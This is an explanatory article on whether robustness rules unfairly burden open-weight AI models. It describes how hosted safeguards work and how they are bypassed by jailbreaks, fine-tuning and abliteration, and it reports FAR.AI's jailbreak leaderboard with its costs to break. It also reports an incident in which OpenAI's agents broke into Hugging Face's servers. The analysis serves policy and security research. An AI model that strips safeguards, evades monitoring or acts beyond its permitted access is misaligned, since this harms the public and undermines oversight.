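# The double-standard objection to safeguard robustness requirements for open-weight AI models

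## Hosted models, downloadable models and their safeguards

The double-standard objection is an argument against rules that make a model's release depend on how well its safeguards withstand deliberate attack. Proponents argue that attackers also get past the safeguards of models that companies keep on their own servers, so such rules penalise open release for lacking a protection that hosted models don't reliably have either. The objection is part of a wider dispute over whether developers should publish capable models for anyone to download. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit such models, while acknowledging that they carry "real and distinct risks", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

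A robustness requirement is a rule or company policy under which a developer may release a model only if its safeguards withstand deliberate attack. OpenAI held itself to such a requirement in the summer of 2026, when it delayed parts of the development and release of its model GPT-6 Astra to strengthen and test protections against misuse (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). A public example is the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which applies to both open and closed models (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

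How strict a robustness requirement should be depends partly on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one over successive releases.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn a prompt into an answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models open source, although most of their developers don't release the training data and code. A hosted model's provider keeps the weights private, so people can use the model only through the provider's servers, either in an app or through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). A safeguard is any measure meant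 to stop a model from helping with serious harm. Some safeguards are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too, but others are separate programs and procedures used alongside the model that aren't included in the download.

### One request to a hosted model

When someone asks a hosted model for laboratory help with a dangerous virus, the provider can consider who is asking before the question reaches the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, factors "account trust signals" into its safeguards, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Conversely, life sciences organisations that Anthropic has verified can use its models with fewer restrictions on biology.

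The check is weaker when the question comes through another company's product. OpenAI advises developers who build on its models to know who their customers are, but according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls providers apply while a model is in use, the platform does not enforce this advice.

The next safeguard is a classifier, a separate and smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. They cover everything the model takes in, including files and web search results, so a passage that the user never typed can trigger a block. The system's response to a block varies. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), blocked biology questions to Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, go to Opus 5 instead. Opus 5 is less capable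 in biology, so it can give a malicious user less help. Virology is one of the subjects that trigger this rerouting, so Fable 5 would probably never answer the virus question.

Classifiers also block some harmless requests, called false positives, and providers accept some of them on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, expecting to frustrate legitimate users, and narrowed the classifier in August 2026. The narrower version still blocks some requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin. False positives can also hinder people responding to an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular library of downloadable models, safeguards on hosted models misclassified the company's own investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the investigation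 instead, CBS News reports.

If the classifier lets the virus question through, the model itself may still decline it, a behaviour produced by refusal training. Developers gather human ratings of answers and train the model towards the highly rated ones. They also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them. A refusal and a classifier block can look much the same to the customer. Anthropic's developer interface labels both "refusal" and uses a further field to identify the classifier if one was involved, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

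The difference between a model and its full deployment matters when reading test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports attacks on the main model without its production safeguards, and cautions that these tests measure only one layer of the company's defences. An attack that succeeds in these tests may still fail against the full deployment. Developers added the other safeguards because they did not trust refusal training to prevent misuse by itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls training the first line of defence, finds it not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, and describes separate input and output classifiers as standard for frontier models.

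If the model starts to answer, an output classifier can cut the answer off partway. Some providers also screen the model's written reasoning or its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Screening activations can take less computing power and time than running a second model over the text, and OpenAI added classifiers of this type with GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor. Using several screens, which engineers call defence in depth, helps because one may catch what another misses. It helps most when the screens fail for different reasons, since a single prompt is then less likely to fool them all.

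The last layer works after the answer has been sent. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes using small, fast classifiers to select material for a larger, slower safety model, which sometimes reviews it afterward to avoid delaying the response. Later review also lets the provider look at many requests together, which helps because the virus question may seem harmless alone but alarming as the fortieth in a series.

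Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as the reason the company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of organisations that had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. By default, staff cannot read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags one. For now, though, some organisations can use Fable 5 with no retention. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces Anthropic's plan to let customers hold the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

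### The same request to a downloaded copy

If the provider publishes the weights of that same model, the same person can run a copy on a private machine without an account. The input and output classifiers are absent too, because they are separate programs on the provider's servers, and the question no longer passes through those servers. The provider has no log to review, so only the person asking knows whether the question was the fortieth in a series.

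Whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model can add back some of the outer layers, but these protect against users only where the operator and the user are different people. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a downloadable classifier that scores each prompt before it reaches the model, leaving the operator to decide whether to block the prompt, log it or pass it to a human reviewer. OpenAI has also published the weights of its gpt-oss-safeguard models. A hospital that runs an open-weight model for its staff has good reason to install a safeguard like these, but the person with the virus question has no reason to install one on their own copy, and nobody can make them.

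Refusal training survives the download because it is stored in the weights. Someone who runs the unaltered copy and asks about the virus may well get a refusal, just as they might have from the bare model on the provider's servers. But they can now alter the model. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it has learned without removing that knowledge, a point that *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policy readers, takes from research on filtered training data. Someone who removes the refusals can therefore still use the dangerous knowledge.

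That research concerns a different sort of protection, in which a developer removes dangerous material from the training data before training begins so that the model never learns it. Because this protection is not a separate layer around the model, it remains when the model is downloaded. However, a user can supply the missing material in the prompt, and the model may be able to work with it, or can train the downloaded copy on specialist texts. Filtering is therefore a greater obstacle to a novice who needs the model to supply both the right documents and the knowledge of how to use them than to someone who already has both.

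### Jailbreaking and tampering

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards without changing its weights. Because the weights stay the same, the model will probably still refuse the next person who asks the same question plainly. The attacker has to use the jailbreak again each time they want help, and on a hosted model each use goes through the provider's classifiers and into its logs.

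Jailbreaks also work on open-weight models. CBS News reports that Mindgard, an AI security company, jailbroke Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, by interfering with the instructions that govern how it responds. When someone runs a private copy of a model, a jailbreak like this only has to get past the refusal training.

A universal jailbreak is a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. Universal jailbreaks matter because someone with a long and difficult project will have many questions, so one forbidden answer is of limited use to them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if its success rate is above 75% in at least one of the domains they tested. They also estimated the dollar cost of finding one with their own tools.

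Their dollar figure, the price of a search, is one measure of the cost to break, which is the money, time and skill an attacker needs to get reliable harmful help from a model. An attack that needs little computing but takes an expert a week is hard for a novice but may be easy for a state.

Tampering means changing a model's weights so that it loses its safeguards or gains harmful skills. One common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the attacker chooses. Another is abliteration, which removes the model's tendency to refuse. Both produce a lastingly altered copy and leave the developer's original unchanged. The copy answers harmful questions from anyone who runs it, without a special prompt. People publish such copies on Hugging Face, so others can use them without knowing how to tamper with a model themselves.

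Users who fine-tune a model for some ordinary purpose can weaken its safety training by accident, and standard tests often miss the damage, as Özcan and colleagues point out. The effort needed to undo a safeguard also varies, since removing a refusal is a different task from teaching a model a subject that its developer filtered out.

### Between open and closed

Many real arrangements fall between a model that never leaves its provider's servers and a copy on a private machine. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models published with their data and code and no restrictions on use. They describe the first four levels as closed, but the fourth lets customers fine-tune a model through an API, and they give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. A customer at that level can change the model's behaviour and might, in principle, weaken its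 refusals. But the altered version stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can still screen its answers or delete it, so much of the outer protection remains in place despite the tampering.

People can use an open-weight model without downloading it. A cloud company or the developer runs the model, and users reach it through an app or an API, much as they would a hosted model. The operator can then register accounts, run classifiers and keep logs. The operator need not be the company that trained the model. For instance, according to *Beyond Training*, Google's cloud platform Vertex AI applies its own filter for suspected child sexual abuse material to images that customers send to Anthropic's models there.

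Such an operator can give an open-weight model every layer of safeguards that the hosted model applied to the virus question. But a user it turns away can download the same weights and run them at home, given suitable hardware, or look for another operator with laxer checks.

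## The objection, premise by premise

The double-standard objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers regularly break the safeguards on hosted models.
2. A rule should not demand of one kind of release a protection that the permitted alternative does not reliably give.
3. Robustness requirements demand that protection of open-weight models.
4. So robustness requirements penalise openness, not risk.

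Premise 3 fits proposals such as that of Özcan and colleagues, who would let risk assessment and demonstrated safety determine how openly a developer releases a model.

In 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Ng used most of this argument against SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he objected that the bill could make developers liable when someone else used their model to cause great harm, and that no developer could rule out such misuse. He accepted that nobody knew how to stop people from fine-tuning away an open model's refusals, but pointed out that jailbreakers also got harmful answers from well-aligned closed models. He expected the bill to hurt open-source developers most.

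The closest recent statement comes from Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and feared that the US government would soon ban or indefinitely delay the most capable open-weight models. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) wrote that people keep jailbreaking model APIs, and that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model even during its most restricted private beta. He thinks that hosted models should in principle be easier to secure, but that their providers have yet to show it.

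Even if premises 1 to 3 are all true, they don't establish the conclusion. They show that a rule holds open models to a standard that hosted models don't meet. To conclude that the rule ignores risk, proponents of the objection must also claim that a broken safeguard does no more damage on a downloaded model than on a hosted one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give two reasons to doubt this claim, although they are broadly sympathetic to open release. Developers cannot revoke copies that people already have, and by default they don't see how those copies are used.

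### "Reliably", "protection" and "penalise"

"Reliably" could mean that nobody can break a safeguard, or that breaking it is so hard that few people manage it. If it means unbreakable, premise 1 is easy to establish. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks "may be impossible", according to a news analysis that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in June 2026. But premise 3 is then true only of rules that demand unbreakable safeguards, and even SB 1047 didn't demand them. Its standard was "reasonable assurance", which the bill distinguished from full or practical certainty. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the open-source research group EleutherAI complained that this definition was open-ended.

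If "reliably" means hard to break, premise 3 becomes more plausible, but premise 1 no longer gives the objection enough support. Suppose specialists need two weeks to jailbreak a hosted model, while a hobbyist can strip the refusals from an open one in an hour. Both can be broken, but a rule that treats them differently reflects a real difference in difficulty. The breadth of a jailbreak matters too. Anthropic described the Fable 5 jailbreak that alarmed US officials in June 2026 as potentially narrow, and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Mythos. Proponents therefore need to compare difficulty and breadth, not just list successful jailbreaks.

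The objection looks strongest when its proponents require hosted safeguards to be unbreakable but judge their own preferred measures more leniently. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes building safeguards into AI chips. Gomes argues that these would make evasion more costly and complex, and compares them to door locks, which are worth having although they don't stop every burglary. If that standard is fair for chips, it is also fair for a provider's classifiers.

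"Protection" can refer to the model alone or to the whole service around it. Open-weight and hosted models look much alike if only the models are compared, but comparing services also counts the outer layers of protection around hosted models. A service can fail in ways that don't involve the model's own safeguards. For example, the outsiders who reached Mythos got past the limits on who could use it, but that is little evidence of whether they could then get dangerous help from it.

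"Penalise" can refer to a rule's wording or to its effects. Some proposals single out open release explicitly. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes repeated bipartisan proposals in the US Congress that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release. Other rules use the same words for everyone but are harder for open developers to satisfy. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told SB 1047's sponsor that his bill privileged closed models. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* argues that developers could give the required assurances only by restricting access altogether. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, similarly calls mandatory safety testing "functionally a ban".

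A rule can affect some people more than others without being unfair. A fire code may burden people who build in timber more than people who build in stone, but the timber builders have a grievance only if their buildings are no more likely to burn. Similarly, a neutral test is unfair to a developer whose open model fails it only if that model is no more dangerous than the hosted models that pass.

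### Equivalence, consistency and marginal risk

People who raise the objection make at least three different claims. One is that open and hosted models are equally unprotected (equivalence). Another is that regulators should hold both to the same test, whatever it is (consistency). A third is that regulators should count only the danger that an open release adds to what already exists (marginal risk). These claims rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

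The clearest source for the equivalence claim is *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten harmful examples were enough to make both models answer most harmful prompts, and fine-tuning OpenAI's model cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though by less. The researchers concluded that open and closed models were on "a relatively even playing field when fine-tuning access is provided".

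The experiment compares an open model with a hosted model that customers can retrain, so it provides no evidence about hosted models that customers can't retrain. It also measures how easily retraining removes refusals, without any later screening of the altered model's outputs. The researchers acknowledged that closed models might prove easier to protect in future, with some loss of privacy, and listed output screening among measures still at an early stage. Such screening has since become standard for frontier models. The 2024 result is sound evidence that fine-tuning access can undo refusal training, but it only weakly supports the claim that a current hosted service is as exposed as a downloaded model.

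Gomes restated the finding in April 2026, saying that the weakness is "not exclusive to open-weight models" because it affects any model whose provider offers fine-tuning. His evidence is the same experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so his paper adds nothing newer to the Stanford result. He does not say that open models need fewer safeguards. He argues that limits on publishing weights do not solve the fine-tuning problem and push users towards unsupervised channels, and that governments should instead build checks into hardware, such as chips that keep signed records of large training runs.

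Equivalence depends on a much stronger version of premise 1 than most people would accept. It requires that attackers can break hosted safeguards and that the rest of the service makes no important difference. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, rejects this. He told CBS News that companies can put safeguards around hosted models, but that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". This is too strong for refusal training, which still works on an unmodified copy, but several defenders of openness agree that hosting helps. The commentary in AI Frontiers accepts that closed access measurably lowers risk at OpenAI and Anthropic. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, opposes bans on open models and argues that firms providing access are often the best placed to detect and stop abuse. This argument for policing APIs presupposes that a hosted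 model has a protection that a private copy lacks.

The argument from consistency doesn't depend on how often hosted safeguards fail. A rule that tested open models and exempted hosted ones would apply two standards even if nobody had ever jailbroken a hosted model. The argument does depend on premise 2, or something like it, and on evidence that a particular rule treats the two kinds of release differently. A government can answer the complaint by testing both. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes this approach, arguing that open models belong in any official review while granting that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed ones. Appeals to consistency can therefore lead to more regulation of open models as easily as to less.

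A regulator who applies the same test to open and hosted models must also choose what to test. Testing only the bare model ignores the classifiers and monitoring that a hosted model's users face. Testing each model as outsiders will encounter it gives the provider credit for those layers, and requires testing the open model after tampering, because its users can tamper with it. Both procedures are consistent, but hosted models do far better when the regulator tests whole deployments. Someone who thinks deployment testing is unfair to open models needs a reason beyond consistency, because it already measures how much harmful help an outsider can get from either kind of model.

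Marginal risk supplies one possible reason, since an outsider who can already get the help elsewhere gains little from another release. Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers, set out a six-step method for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, both technical and legal.
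4. Assess the evidence that open models add to the risk, given the existing dangers and defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk, including with new measures.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Premise 1 is relevant at the fourth step. The researchers say that an analyst may compare open release with access through an API, but must then examine how well the API's safeguards work and not assume that closed release is intrinsically safer. Frequent jailbreaks raise the baseline and so reduce the risk that an open release adds. But the baseline also includes web search, older software and open models that people have already downloaded. Even if hosted safeguards worked perfectly, an open release might add little risk because the same help was already available from these other sources. Refuting equivalence therefore doesn't refute the marginal-risk claim,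 just as it doesn't refute consistency.

The method doesn't favour open models in every case. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two threats in 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, and non-experts could use the tuned models far more easily than photo-editing software. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded overall that research could not yet establish the marginal risk for many threats, which is different from showing that the risk was small.

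The judgement about software flaws is dated. In 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for such flaws with open models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In July 2026, as Stout recounts, OpenAI's agents chained together several previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers. Those agents used a closed developer's models, so the break-in does not directly measure what open models add, but it does show that an assessment based on the models of 2024 needs repeating. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported in August 2026 that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

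OpenAI used marginal-risk reasoning when it released gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight language model. Before publishing the weights, the company fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that this version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this comparison rests on a "moving target" and that OpenAI made it without outside oversight. The first complaint applies to any marginal test, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method, which offers no way to weigh benefits against added risk and covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

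### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute became much more public after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. As the Trump administration considered action against Chinese open models, Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Mozilla. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 235 signatories by 2 August and says that Microsoft shepherded the letter. OpenAI and Google signed after first abstaining.

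The signatories use a form of premise 1 when they write that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They ask policymakers to tie protections to demonstrated harms instead of assuming that closed systems are safer by default. They add that a few closed models would become single points of failure, whereas many researchers can examine an open model and help to fix it. But they also acknowledge that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, which is at odds with treating open and closed models as fully equivalent. The signatories oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", but they do not argue against testing a model's safeguards before release. Their argument is therefore related to the double-standard objection but different from it, and people who cite them against robustness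 requirements have to supply premises 2 and 3 themselves.

Other defenders of open release draw on the Hugging Face break-in. Stout says that frontier laboratories should show they can contain their own agents before asking for limits on open models. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (July 2026), Ng contrasts the closed model that made the attack with the open one that helped in the defence. Neither point establishes premise 1, because no outsider had to defeat the safeguards that protect the public service. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* notes that OpenAI had reduced the model's cyber refusals for an internal evaluation. The incident is good evidence that a closed developer can fail to contain its models. The Cato Institute argues more generally for flexibility and competition, and denies that open models are inherently more dangerous. Its argument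 does not rely on jailbreaks.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the letter and replied on 27 July in a company statement. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or severe repression. He thinks whether models are open is irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for an army or a security ministry.

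His secondary worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open-weight models potentially pose a higher risk here, because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since the likely attackers are not legitimate American businesses.

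Amodei supports three measures instead. The first is for the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. The second is for it to deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on huge numbers of another model's answers. The third is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. He says testing would have to be global and include China to work, and he considers this possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

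He agrees with the letter's signatories that open models widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, because an attacker might quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He wants tests to determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

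Amodei appears to treat open and closed models consistently, since he wants one requirement for both. How that requirement would affect open models depends on details he leaves out. He names the risks to test for but gives no pass mark, and doesn't say whether testers should examine the bare model, the deployed service or a copy after tampering. Astral Codex Ten calls the statement ambiguous because it supports only models without dangerous capabilities, and the next generation of open models may well have them. Iaso also complains that the statement is vague, and predicts that testing would confine progress to large companies. That may prove true for some versions of the test, but it is too early to predict it for all of them.

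Companies on both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and Amodei acknowledges that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American AI companies from competition, though he says this has never been his goal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Lambert calls Anthropic's campaign against distillation regulatory capture. He also notes that Microsoft and Meta have business reasons to want cheap open models, which increase demand for their other products. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, and Amodei's first proposal would restrict its market. Andreessen Horowitz, which signed the letter, told California's legislators in 2024 that it held investments in nearly 100 AI developers,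 including open-source ones. Kapoor's co-authors include staff of Meta and Hugging Face, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

A company's position doesn't always follow from its business. OpenAI and Google signed even though they mainly sell hosted models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had meanwhile argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development, according to Stout.

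### Whether to lower the bar or raise it

If the objection is sound, regulators have a reason to treat open and hosted models more alike. They could either excuse open models from a protection that hosted models lack or require hosted models to have it too. Choosing between these requires judging whether the present risk from hosted models is acceptable, which none of the four steps addresses. If a government has examined that risk and accepted it, it has some reason to accept an open release that is no worse. But if hosted models reached the market only because nobody tested them properly, their weakness is a poor reason to excuse open models.

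Some proponents of the objection point towards a stricter rule. Lambert writes that if Anthropic's models have a truly dangerous capability, the only coherent course is to keep it out of any API that customers can query directly. In June 2026, the US government responded to a jailbreak of a hosted model with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, as the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes. Henderson and colleagues ask for more investment in safeguards that survive fine-tuning on both open and closed models, and want policymakers to concentrate on downstream use instead of the distinction between the two. Ng, by contrast, wants regulators to regulate applications instead of models, which would remove the requirement for everyone.

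The marginal-risk claim gives more support to leniency, because it lets a developer discount dangers that already exist. That support weakens if governments tighten the rules for hosted models. Once a provider blocks some kind of help, an open model that offers the same help adds more risk than before. This does not apply to help that people can already get from models they have downloaded, because new rules for hosted services cannot remove it.

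If hosted safeguards became reliable and open models still could not match them, premise 1 would be false. A rule requiring the same protection from open models would then hold them to a standard that hosted models already met. Defenders of open release could still argue that its benefits to research, competition and privacy justify some extra risk. That is a serious argument, but those who make it concede that the rule reflects a real difference in risk, and they need to estimate how much those benefits are worth.

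## How well the safeguards of hosted models hold

Until recently it was hard to test premise 1, that attackers regularly break the safeguards on hosted models. Developers described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with its predecessor, so outsiders couldn't compare one company's safeguards with another's. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, published the AI Security Leaderboard, which reports the results of running the same attacks on four leading hosted models. Its researchers broke the safeguards of two models cheaply and could not break those of the other two. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, including recent models from a company that did well on the leaderboard.

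### The AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They used each model through its API, so an attack had to get past any safeguards the provider applied there as well as the model's refusal training. They combined 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. Of these, 1,000 were random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) put together the other 500.

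The researchers tested the candidates in five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. To count as a universal jailbreak, a candidate had to pass three rounds in a domain. It had to succeed on at least half of eight harmful requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72.

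Half of the requests asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim. Outside experts reviewed the technical requests and agreed less about those on chemistry and explosives, where a question without a stated purpose can more easily be innocent. Some of the successful jailbreaks in those areas may therefore be less alarming than they look, but the models refused almost all of those questions when the researchers asked them without a jailbreak.

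Automated graders counted an answer as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content on a checklist. In a comparison with human judgements of 600 answers, the graders counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the number of jailbreaks reported below is probably too low.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built candidates | Average spend per jailbreak in the random search |
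|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The researchers also found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But newer models aren't necessarily better protected. The random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3. *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not*, a separate benchmark by the security vendor F5 Labs, gave Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.20, the lowest on its leaderboard in August 2026. Grok 4.3 had scored 70.28.

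Biology was an exception to Grok's decline. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, and the random search found none for biology on any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical results don't support that claim for biology, at least if it means that the model helped reliably.

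In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave said he thinks biology is better protected partly because companies started there and made voluntary commitments about it. It is also easier to separate dangerous questions from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry. International conventions already name the chemical weapons agents, and the sensitive knowledge about making them overlaps with what ordinary industry uses. If he is right, SpaceXAI and Google know how to build strong safeguards but have not yet done so for every domain.

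### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 is an average. The researchers divided what they spent on the random search of Grok 4.5 by the 63 universal jailbreaks it produced. For cyberattacks alone, the same calculation gives $24. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 could be small variations on the same idea. The researchers therefore also estimated what an attacker would expect to spend before finding the first one:

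cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

An attacker has to try more candidates when fewer of them work. About one random candidate in 16 worked in at least one domain on Grok 4.5, compared with about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers raised their estimate of the number of tries needed where the successful candidates resembled one another, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer independent chances than ten different tricks.

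The researchers assumed an attacker who tests each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, then runs only the promising ones on about 100. On that assumption, a first universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where the random search broke it, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same domains. An attacker who skipped the eight-request test would pay up to $954 for Grok and about $6,200 for Gemini.

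Both methods rank the models in the same order, but the dollar amounts alone are weak evidence. By the simple average, Grok 4.5 is cheapest to break on cyberattacks, but by the stricter estimate, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four domains where the random search broke it. The claim in FAR.AI's announcement that Gemini broke for under $300 is true only of the simple average.

The announcement also gives a figure of $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is a minimum estimated from a search that found no working candidates. If none of *n* randomly chosen candidates works, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in every *n* would work. Rarer candidates take longer to find, so the researchers converted this limit into a cost of at least $14,200. The same minimum applies to biology on Grok 4.5 and to every domain on Fable 5. It reflects how many candidates the researchers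 tried, so it can't show which of the unbroken models is stronger.

All these figures cover payments for using the models, but not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues therefore describe them as a relative measure of difficulty for attackers who don't have the toolkit. But some of the techniques came from public forums and code repositories, and a person could find them there in about fifteen minutes, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

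The figures also don't account for an attacker's skill. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and about 2%. The expert's gains were mostly in domains where random search had already succeeded, and the expert had no success against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the expert was one person working from a fixed set of techniques, and the researchers didn't tune the attacks to any particular model.

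The researchers also didn't check whether the jailbroken answers were correct. This matters because a jailbreak can make a model less competent, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Gleave cites work from ETH Zurich in which accuracy fell by up to 92% in one case. But in newer Anthropic research that Gleave also cites, the effect almost disappears in the most capable models, so providers can't count on jailbroken answers being useless.

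### A minimum that some hosted models already meet

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. The first version requires that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds FAR.AI tested can reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says developers can meet this requirement with publicly described defences that several of them already use, such as input and output classifiers.

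The standard is deliberately low. A model that meets it may still be vulnerable to other attacks, as FAR.AI acknowledges, but one that fails has weaknesses that better engineering could have prevented. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. That requirement would be modest, and some hosted models can already meet it, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test. FAR.AI has left open-weight models out of the first edition while it works out a fair standard for them.

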